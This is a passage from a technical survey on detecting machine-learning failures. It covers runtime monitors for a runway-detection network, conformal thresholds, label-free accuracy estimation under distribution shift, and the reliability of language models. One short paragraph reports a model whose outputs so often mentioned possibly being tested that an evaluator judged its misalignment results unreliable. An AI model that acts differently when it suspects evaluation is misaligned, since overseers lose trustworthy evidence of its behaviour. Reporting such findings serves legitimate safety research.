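| Street numbers with some digits left out of training | 14.7% | 12.4% |

The distance score did better in the two tests with new classes, the kind of test OOD researchers usually run. It did worse on images that belonged to one of the network's classes, and a landing system mostly processes images like these.

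Some earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax because of rounding. When a network is very confident, many of its highest probabilities can round to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank those outputs. On CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raised the transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

Later work supports the main finding. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple probability scores were best at catching misclassifications for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The best OOD detector depended on the network and on how far the new images were from the familiar ones. They also describe a program that uses the geometry of a network's features to shortlist detectors, without any OOD data. But they score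 each shortlist by its best member, so developers would still have to work out which detector that is.

AURC has a flaw of its own, because a single error with very high confidence can dominate it. Suppose a network gives ten outputs, two of them wrong, and two scores rank the outputs from most to least trusted:

| Positions of the two errors | AUROC for errors | AURC | Average share of all outputs that are accepted errors |
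|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 10th | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

In the first row, the threshold accepts one output, which is wrong, so the selective risk is 100% even though only one error gets through. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes AUGRC, which averages the quantity in the last column, the share of all inputs that are accepted errors. If the scores rank outputs at random, AUGRC is half the classifier's error rate.

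Developers can also compare a monitor with the best one possible, which would rank every correct output above every error. If a classifier is right on 80% of inputs, for example, a perfect monitor would accept no errors until it accepted more than 80% of inputs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this ideal ranking the selective-classification gap. They trace it to inputs with no certain answer, limits of the model, poor ranking, too little data, and other causes such as distribution shift. Calibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to match how often the model is right, does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the order of the outputs.

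### Three monitors for a runway network

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on the same runway-detection network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5 that is fast enough for use in flight. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all within the landing cone, and used another 1,458 images of 5 runways for validation. Images of the same runway are very similar, so no runway appears in both sets. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some images from outside the ODD.

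An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or draws a box in the wrong place. Without a monitor, this happened on 20.2% of test images. The paper also gives a recall of 78.1%. Each image contains one runway, so this recall implies errors on at least 21.9% of images, which is higher than the reported 20.2%. The error rate and the recall may come from different confidence thresholds.

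**ODD rules.** This monitor checks the aircraft's position and orientation against the six ranges of the landing cone, before the network runs.

**Image properties.** The second monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and quantity of edges. The researchers fitted a curve to each property's distribution in the training images and set limits that exclude extreme values, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its limits.

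The box abstraction monitor runs after the network and examines numbers from the network's last layer before the output. The researchers collected these numbers for correct detections in the training images, divided them into groups and enclosed each group in a box that records the range of every number. The monitor rejects a detection that falls outside all the boxes.

Dario and colleagues report safety gain (errors the monitor rejects), residual hazard (errors it accepts) and availability cost (correct outputs it rejects), each as a share of all images.

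The last column of the table shows how many errors the system would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random. Dario and colleagues don't make this comparison, but each entry can be calculated from their figures by multiplying the share of images rejected by the 20.2% error rate.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
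|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 3.9% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 2.1% |
| ODD rules and image properties | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 7.0% |
| ODD rules and boxes | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 5.6% |
| Image properties and boxes | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 5.5% |
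| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 8.2% |

Together, the monitors reject 40.8% of all images and cut accepted errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images. That is a reduction of 9.7 percentage points, but rejecting the same share of images at random would give a reduction of 8.2 points. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accept. A perfect ranking would accept no errors at this rejection rate.

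Of the three monitors, only the box monitor does much better than random rejection. It catches 4.0 percentage points of error where random rejection would catch 2.1, so errors are nearly twice as common among the images it rejects as in the whole test set. The model gets about 22% of the images rejected by the ODD rules wrong, compared with 20% of all images, and chance could explain a difference of that size. Adding the image-property monitor to the other two catches another 2.3 points of error by rejecting another 13.1% of images, which is no better than rejecting the same number at random.

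The monitors' combined gain nearly equals the sum of their separate gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other. The result shows that the monitors mostly reject different images. It is weak evidence that each detects a different cause of error, because monitors that rejected images at random, independently of one another, would show much the same pattern. Three such monitors with these rejection rates would catch 10.1 points of error if their separate gains were added, and 8.6 points when used together.

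The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD rules, which are meant to keep the network within the conditions for which its developers can justify its use. But it shows that developers shouldn't expect the rules to remove many errors as well, since this network's errors are nearly as common inside the ODD's geometric limits as outside them.

### Perfect scores from rejecting everything

The image-property monitor seems much better in a second experiment. Dario and colleagues added five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels. These are its results for noise and fog:

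| Corruption | Network errors | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, small | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 0.2% |
| Noise, medium | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| Noise, large | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 0 |
| Fog, small | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 60.0% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 21.4% |
| Fog, large | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 5.3% |

The monitor's residual hazard is zero at all three noise levels because it rejects all or nearly all images. With small noise, the network is still right on two-thirds of the images, and the monitor discards almost all of those correct predictions. In small fog, rejecting 40% of images at random would catch 9.7 points of error, slightly more than the monitor's 8.9. The monitor detects the change in conditions but can't identify which images the network will get wrong under them.

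That can still be useful if bad conditions are rare. Suppose 1% of images have large noise and the rest resemble the ordinary test set. The monitor would then catch 4.9 points of error, compared with 4.1 for random rejection at the same rate. Dario and colleagues similarly argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for abnormal images that seldom occur.

The box monitor has the opposite weakness and does worse than random rejection when the noise is large. It catches only 4.7 of the 81.6 points of error, while rejecting outputs at random at the same rate would catch 10.8. One likely reason is that it checks the boxes the network draws, so it has little to check when noise stops the network from finding a runway. The result supports the researchers' decision to check the image first and the network's features afterwards. But they conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs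 for use in a safety-critical system.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction lets developers choose a threshold with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the network works. It needs held-back examples with known answers, called calibration data. For a network that finds the runway's four corners, it could work like this:

1. The developers collect 999 images, each from a different approach, that they haven't used for training.
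2. For each image, they measure the distance in pixels between each predicted corner and its true position, and record the largest of the four as the image's score.
3. They sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold, q.
4. In flight, the program draws a circle of radius q around each predicted corner.

If a new runway image comes from the same source as the other 999, there is at least a 90% chance that all four of its true corners lie inside their circles. This is because its unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list of all the scores, so it has a 900/1,000 chance of taking one of the first 900 places, where it is no larger than q. With n scores and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

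The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely. Independent images from one distribution satisfy this condition. A foggy new image would break it if the calibration images are clear, because the new image's score would probably fall near the end of the list. Taking 999 successive images from a few approaches would also break the condition.

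The 90% is an average over images, so the circles can meet it and still miss on every image in some group, such as hazy approaches. The guarantee limits how often the circles miss, but not the size of the circles. With 999 scores, the highest possible guarantee is 99.9%, which requires setting q to the largest score. To guarantee a miss rate of at most one in a million, developers would need at least 999,999 calibration images.

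**False alarms.** The same calculation can set an alarm threshold for a whole operation. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The method calibrates the threshold using the highest uncertainty score from each successful attempt at a task. The chance of any false alarm during a new successful attempt in familiar conditions is then at most α. For a landing system, this would limit the share of ordinary approaches with a false alarm, however many images the camera takes. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, and it no longer holds when conditions change.

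*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the error rate among accepted outputs for each possible threshold, using an exact formula that also works when some accepted outputs are wrong. It compares 315 combinations of score, threshold and amount of calibration data, so each bound has to be strict enough to allow for the chance that one combination looks good by luck. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, a rule that makes no errors on the calibration images it accepts must accept at least 171 of them, compared with 59 for a single rule chosen in advance.

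The study used one CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. With 1,000 calibration images, the rule based on the entropy of the class probabilities accepted 84.8% of test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. With 250 calibration images, neither a distance score nor a combination of distance, confidence and entropy could guarantee the 5% limit. These results fit the findings of Jaeger and colleagues, but they are weak evidence because the study used only one network and tested no shifted data.

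### Recovering the guarantee after a shift

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in how often different inputs occur. It multiplies the importance of each calibration score by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

where p_old(x) and p_new(x) are how common inputs like x are in the calibration data and in current use. Suppose low sun affects 10% of calibration images but 50% of approaches next season. Each low-sun image then gets a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of about 0.56. The threshold becomes the point below which 90% of the total weight lies, after the program has also allowed for the new image's own weight.

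Weighting the scores restores the 90% guarantee if the weights are exact and inputs of each kind still have the same distribution of right answers. It also makes the data less informative, so the 999 weighted scores in this example carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If the calibration data contain no fog, weighting can't correct for it, because there are no foggy scores to weight.

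Adaptive conformal prediction needs no description of the shift, but it does need right answers during operation. After each image, the program adjusts its allowed error rate:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss),

where α is the target rate, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and miss is 1 if a true corner was outside its circle and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next circles larger. A success raises it by 0.1 points. If the rate falls to zero, the circles become unlimited and can't miss.

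Over an approach of 750 images, these rules allow at most 85 misses in any weather. But all 85 could occur in the last eight and a half seconds, after a long run of easy images has shrunk the circles. In thick fog, the program could also meet its target by drawing circles that cover the whole picture, which wouldn't help the aircraft land. And if the right answers come from satellite navigation, the program loses them when satellite navigation fails, which may be when the aircraft most needs the camera.

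### When the system cannot stop

A monitor improves safety only if the system has something better to do after a rejection. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, study a self-parking car. The car must not collide with pedestrians unless its speed is zero, and it has an emergency brake. In retinal screening, a specialist can examine a photograph that the program rejects. Braking and specialist review have drawbacks, but they give people or the system time to decide what to do next.

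An aircraft on approach has to keep flying, but it can ignore a single rejected image and estimate its position from other sensors and earlier images. If too many images are rejected, the pilots or an automatic system can take over with other guidance, or the aircraft can go around, which means climbing away to try again or divert. A go-around uses fuel and adds work for the crew. If fog caused the rejections, a second attempt may run into the same fog.

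The system should reject an output when the probability that it is wrong is greater than R/L, where L is the loss from using a wrong output and R is the loss from ignoring any output. If a wrong position is 20 times as bad as a missing one, the system should reject any output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Images that pass all three runway monitors have an average error rate of 17.7%, so at that ratio, a system with only the monitors' results to go on should reject the outputs for all of them. That may be too strict for this network, because the experiment counts a slightly misplaced box as an error, and such a box may do little harm.

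The harm from a monitor's errors also changes during the approach. At 3 nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft has over a minute to respond, and ignoring some images does little harm. Close to the ground, a wrong position and a sudden loss of the camera are both more dangerous. A threshold that suits one part of the approach may therefore be wrong for another.

Rejections also matter more when they are consecutive. If the three monitors rejected 40.8% of images at random, a camera taking ten images a second would go a full second without an accepted image on only about 1 approach in 18. But noise, fog or a dirty lens would affect many images in a row, and the image-property monitor rejected every image with medium or large noise. Dario and colleagues treat each image separately, so their availability cost doesn't show how many landings would go too long without an accepted image.

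## Estimating accuracy on new data before labels exist

A monitor checks one output at a time. A hospital considering a model, or an airline adding a destination, also wants to know how often the model will be wrong at the new site. It can usually collect images there long before anyone has labelled them, so researchers try to estimate the failure rate from the unlabelled images and the model's outputs.

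### Counting errors with a threshold

The simplest estimate is average confidence, the mean probability the model gives its predicted class across the new inputs. It tends to be too high because networks are often overconfident. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of labelled validation images from one hospital. The developers set a confidence threshold so that 10% of those images fall below it, matching the error rate. If 25% of a new hospital's images fall below that threshold, they predict 75% accuracy there.

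The images below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong, because only the totals have to match. In an invented example, 1,000 validation images include 60 errors among the 100 images below the threshold and 40 among the 900 above it. Of 1,000 new images, 250 are below the threshold, and the classifier is again wrong on 60% of these, or 150. The result then depends on the other 750:

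| Errors among the 750 confident outputs | All errors | True accuracy | ATC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 183 | 81.7% | 75% |
| 100 | 250 | 75.0% | 75% |
| 300 | 450 | 55.0% | 75% |

In the first row, confident outputs are as reliable as they were at the old hospital, and ATC underestimates the accuracy. In the second row, confident outputs are wrong three times as often, and ATC's estimate is correct. In the third row, ATC overstates the accuracy by 20 points. The estimate depends only on the confidence scores, so additional confident errors don't change it. Developers of a runway network could use its stated standard deviations as the score, but ATC would then count an image like the one with the misplaced far end as a success if its deviations were small enough.

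ATC nevertheless did much better than average confidence in the tests by Garg and colleagues. These are the average errors in percentage points, after the researchers had calibrated each network on the old data:

| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, familiar varieties of animal | 10.5 | 4.2 |
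| Living-17, new varieties | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new varieties of object | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The errors are largest when the new images show varieties of a class that were missing from the training data. The same problem could arise at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier under every kind of shift. This holds even if developers know the old distribution perfectly, including the right answers, and know how common every input is in the new data. They can determine accuracy on the new data only if a further assumption fixes how likely each answer is for each new input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also work out the best possible classifier.

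An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. A program reports illness whenever a chest X-ray shows a shadow. At the old hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and 180 of them have a shadow. Another 80 shadows appear among the 800 healthy patients. The program is wrong about 100 patients, or 10%. At the new hospital, 500 of 1,000 X-rays show a shadow, compared with 260 at the old one.

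| Possible explanation | Share of patients with a shadow who are ill | Program's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The illness is more common but looks the same | 90% | 10.0% |
| A shadow indicates illness as often as before | 69% | 16.7% |
| A different scanner adds shadows to healthy patients' X-rays | 36% | 34.0% |

All three explanations fit the unlabelled X-rays equally well. If the developers can justify one of the first two, they can calculate the new error rate by reweighting the old patients. The first is label shift, in which the answers change in frequency but each answer produces the same kinds of input. Each old patient then gets a weight of p_new(y)/p_old(y), where y is the right answer for that patient. Here, the weight is 2.5 for every ill patient and 0.625 for every healthy one.

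In the second case, the weight is p_new(x)/p_old(x), as in weighted conformal prediction. Garg and colleagues call this case covariate shift, but their definition is stricter than the one used so far because it also requires every new input to be of a kind that occurs in the old data.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most research on this problem relies on strong assumptions about where a change in the data comes from. It addresses population changes and data faults that occur together. A hospital with different patients and a different scanner would need to distinguish the two, because they have opposite implications for whether a shadow on a scan indicates illness.

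ATC also relies on an assumption, though less explicitly. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's estimate is correct in a simplified setting with a reliable feature and a misleading one, where only the link between the misleading feature and the answer changes. If the new data also lack the examples in which the reliable feature is strongest, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

### A worst-case bound

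Developers who can't justify any of these assumptions can still use a bound that holds for every shift:

error after ≤ error before + TV(old, new).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Here, both are joint distributions over inputs and their correct answers. "The model is wrong" is one such event, so the error rate can't rise by more than the distance. If the error rate is 2% and the distance is 0.3, the new error rate is at most 32%.

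The bound can be reached. Suppose two clinics photograph the same mix of skin lesions, but only the second counts a borderline type, which makes up 30% of the photographs, as cancer. A model that is always right about that type by the first clinic's rule is always wrong about it by the second's, so its error rate rises from 2% at the first clinic to 32% at the second.

This is also why developers can't estimate the joint distance from inputs alone. The distance between the two sets of photographs is 0, and the joint distance of 0.3 comes entirely from the labelling rule. Unlabelled inputs can show that the joint distance is at least a certain size, but not that it is small. For example, if a detector flags 95% of new images and 5% of old ones, the joint distance must be at least 0.9. The upper bound on the error rate is then at least 92%, even if the model is just as accurate on the new images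 as on the old.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that real shifts are often far more regular than this bound suggests. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line,

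Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ from the bell-curve example and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Training a network for longer or on more images moved it along the line but not off it.

The line fitted closely for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on newly collected versions of the test sets, for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, and for satellite images from later years. It also held for networks that estimate the position of household objects in rendered images with altered lighting and textures. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

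A developer could use such a line to predict the accuracy of a new model, but fitting it requires labelled data from the new place. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, instead measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks usually followed nearly the same one. A developer can therefore fit a and b to the agreement rates, then apply them to each network's known accuracy on familiar data to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

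For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, the agreement line has slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on familiar images has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6%. The true accuracy line gives 87.9%. The two lines differ more for CIFAR-10.2, another new test set, where the agreement line gives 87.6% for the same network and the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

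The table shows how well both lines fitted on several datasets, measured by R², the share of the variation that each line explains. It also gives the average errors, in percentage points, of ATC and of ALine-D, a version of the method that adds each network's agreement with the others on the new data.

| New data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | ALine-D error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
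| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Later satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife at new locations | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

Baek and colleagues say the error is at most 2 points where agreement follows a line, but their result for CIFAR-10.2 is nearly twice that. The method's main advantage is that developers can check the fit of the agreement line before relying on it. In the last two rows, they could have seen from the poor fit, without any labels, that the estimates might be unreliable.

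The method needs at least three networks, though copies saved at different stages of a single training run can be enough. With such copies, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The method doesn't work for other kinds of model, such as random forests, because their agreement follows a different line from their accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes how to get enough variety among networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models, by starting each network's last layer from different random weights and using several pretrained models.

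### Equal test scores, different failures

The tissue images come from Camelyon17, a dataset for testing whether a network can detect tumours in patches of tissue. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation reduced it but did not remove it.

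D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. The training data and the test score don't specify which of many possible models a developer will get. Models with equal test accuracy can behave differently under stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions, so the ordinary test data can't show which will fail. One tissue network might rely on the shape of cells and another partly on the colour of the stain, and both would pass at hospitals where the colour is a reliable guide.

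Sometimes the line slopes downwards, so the models with the best test scores do worst on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this reversal with satellite images. They linked the type of object in each image to its geographic region in the training data, corrupted labels with probability 0.5, and trained networks until they fitted every label. Among these networks, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. The slope was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

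Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear model. To fit an image with a wrong label, a model has to rely on irrelevant details. Each detail has little effect on familiar data, but a shift that alters many of them at once can change the predicted class. In their simulations, larger datasets with noisy labels raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on new data, because there were also more wrong labels to memorise.

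The satellite experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but its label corruption was too extreme to show how often one does. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report that higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data in several real datasets. They warn that researchers who choose models by accuracy on familiar data will, in these cases, miss both the best models for new data and the inverse pattern itself.

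### Benchmarks and newer estimators

Most earlier researchers had tested their estimators on a few datasets, often with artificial corruptions. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 10 methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranks the models by their true accuracy on the new data, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. COTT, the last method in the table, compares the classes the model predicts on new data with the true classes in the old validation data.

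| New data | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wildlife at new locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Faces, worst-served group (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays, worst-served group (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

Agreement and COTT rank models correctly on some datasets and backwards on others. Without labels, a developer can't tell which kind of dataset a new hospital will provide, and so can't know when to reverse the ranking. For agreement, checking the fit to the line first would probably have excluded the tissue images, where Baek and colleagues found a poor fit.

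Yu and colleagues suggest that confident errors cause the failures in the last two rows. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so networks confidently label blond men as not blond. The methods kept working when the researchers grouped another dataset by class, without such a misleading link.

If a network's own confidence is unreliable, an outside model might help. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, which combines the network's class probabilities with those of a vision-language model such as CLIP. FRAP uses the combined probabilities in place of the true labels and measures how closely the network agrees with them. It then sets a threshold on that measure, as ATC does.

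FRAP's error with CLIP averaged 6.5 percentage points over 18 groups of shifted data, compared with 6.7 for COTT and about 8.5 for ATC. With SigLIP, a similar model, FRAP's error averaged 7.3 points, or 5.7 when the researchers kept SigLIP's own scaling. The advantage over COTT is small, and some of the advantage over ATC may not come from the outside model's knowledge, because the average error was still slightly below ATC's, at 8.1 points, when the researchers replaced that model with random class probabilities.

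The errors behind these averages also vary widely. FRAP with CLIP was off by 2.1 points on natural shifts of CIFAR-10 and by 12.4 on handwritten digits, where average confidence was off by only 2.0. On the CIFAR-10 data, ATC was off by 12 to 13 points, although Garg and colleagues had reported about 3. One likely reason is that the newer study also tested networks from different stages of training. An estimator's published error therefore depends heavily on the models and datasets tested, so a developer can't expect the same error at a new site.

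Overall accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a program that calls every patient healthy is 99% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that estimates accuracy after adjusting confidence separately for each class. This lets it also estimate sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the program finds. In 6,572 test settings that included medical scans, MOVAL reduced the estimation error by a reported 43% for real-world classification tasks and by over 50% for segmentation, in which a network outlines an object such as a tumour. MOVAL bases its adjustments on labelled data from the old site, so its estimates can still be wrong if a shift makes the network more confident in its mistakes.

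Other recent methods also depend on something staying the same. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes POT, which uses the proportion of each label in the training data as its reference instead of the proportions that the model currently predicts. This reference is appropriate as long as the true proportions in the new data resemble those in training. Most of POT's estimates of the error rate were within 10 percentage points of the true rate.

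*STAMP* (2026) uses no data from the new site. It ranks models by how well their features group images by meaning. The rank correlation with accuracy on shifted data was at least 0.84 on three medical datasets and 0.91 on five collections of ordinary photographs. This could help a hospital choose between models, but the score doesn't estimate how often the chosen model will fail. The ranking is also the same for every new hospital, so it must be wrong for some of them if the best model varies between hospitals.

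For language models, *Operadic consistency* (2026) describes a regression that predicts accuracy on a set of questions to within about 3 points on average.

### What a few labels add

Labelling a random sample from the new site avoids all these assumptions about the shift. The number of labels needed to estimate accuracy to within α, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, is at most

n = ln(2/δ) / (2α²).

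738 labelled images are enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of what has changed or how complicated the model is. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for fresh labelled examples. It also proves that an evaluator who has only the model's training examples and unlabelled inputs needs at least as many labels as the VC dimension of the possible labelling rules, however much unlabelled data is available.

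Much smaller labelled samples can estimate accuracy about as well as the best label-free methods. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured on 25 random labelled images will be off by about 6.3 points on average, slightly better than FRAP's 6.5. With 200 images, the average error falls to about 2.3 points. Supporting a claim that a model makes very few errors still takes thousands of labels, by the rule of three.

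Labels are easy to get for a landing system when satellite navigation can supply the aircraft's position for each recorded image. They are harder to get in a hospital, where a specialist has to read every scan and some diagnoses take months to confirm. A hospital could label a random sample when it installs the model and use ATC to watch for changes between samples. If the estimate drops from 90% to 75%, staff have a reason to label another sample early. They still have to take the next sample on schedule if the estimate stays at 90%, because confident errors may have increased.

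## Language models and agents without a stated domain

A hospital that labels 200 scans from a new site at least knows what its model's inputs are and what counts as a right answer. A large language model, which generates text one short piece at a time, accepts any text, and people use the same model to add numbers, summarise contracts and write programs. Developers also connect language models to tools, creating agents that can send emails or run code. No list of ranges could cover all these uses, so there is no operational design domain (ODD) for a program to check inputs against.

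Developers usually keep the training data private, so outside engineers don't know the training distribution either. Without the training examples, they can't fit a Mahalanobis distance or rule out that a test question was in the training data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, warn that a model may get such a question right only because it has memorised it.

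### What developers publish instead

Developers publish product pages that describe intended uses, usage policies that list forbidden ones, and system cards that report a particular model's test results and known limitations. The table shows some invented examples of such statements.

| Statement | What a check needs | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts up to 150,000 words | A word count | Yes |
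| For users aged 18 or over | Account records | Yes, if the records are right |
| Works in English, French and Spanish | A program that recognises languages | Usually |
| Not for legal advice | A judgement about the request's meaning | Only with another model, which makes mistakes |
| A person must review important decisions | Knowledge of what the user does with the output | No |
| May state false information | The right answer | No |

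The first three checks are easy but provide little evidence that an answer will be right. The ban on legal advice is like the landing domain's condition that nothing may hide the runway. To check for legal advice, a program has to interpret the text, which is the kind of task the language model was meant to do.

Published limitations can still be informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document about a model that an outside evaluator declined to assess for misalignment. The model's outputs referred to a possible test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Readers can use this to judge how much to trust the safety tests, but a program could not use it to decide which requests to reject.

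### Whether easy tasks are safe

Users might try to define a domain by difficulty, expecting a model that solves hard problems to be reliable on easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). The tasks included additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities and science questions. The researchers rated each problem from 0 to 100 by how often people expected an average person to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, while unscrambling a 16-letter word scored 97.

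Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so people's expectations were somewhat useful. But the researchers found no range of difficulty in which errors were unlikely. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest tasks. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty. It came closest to a safe range on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

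The researchers also counted how often the models avoided a question, for example by declining to answer. Earlier models did this often, while GPT-4 almost never did and gave wrong answers to many of the questions they had avoided. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely increased faster than errors did. People who checked the outputs often accepted wrong ones. They were reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple.

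These results are dated, because GPT-4 is from 2023 and the study left out models that use tools or work through a problem in many steps before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and hand-picked examples can't show how often a model fails.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer generations of models are more consistent: on tasks a model can solve at least sometimes, they succeed in a larger share of repeated attempts. This was true on every benchmark except HealthBench. The gains were larger on harder tasks in three of the benchmarks, which cover cybersecurity, mathematics and command-line work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that agents' confidence becomes a slightly worse guide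 to their success as tasks get harder.

Neither result shows that a model almost never fails on some range of easy tasks. To show that, testers would need to sample thousands of easy tasks from those users actually give the model and find no errors.

A language model's own difficulty ratings don't reliably predict where it will fail. For *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a researcher gave language models a graduate economics exam and separately asked them to rate each problem's difficulty without solving it. The paper reports that the models could identify the very hardest problems, but their other ratings were barely related to their success. Adding misleading information hurt their performance most on the problems they had rated as easy.

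### Predicting which questions a model will get wrong

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a language model will answer a given question correctly. To train one, developers run the language model on questions with known answers and record which it gets right. They then train a classifier to predict those results from the question alone. Unlike most scores used in selective prediction, the assessor's score is available before the language model answers.

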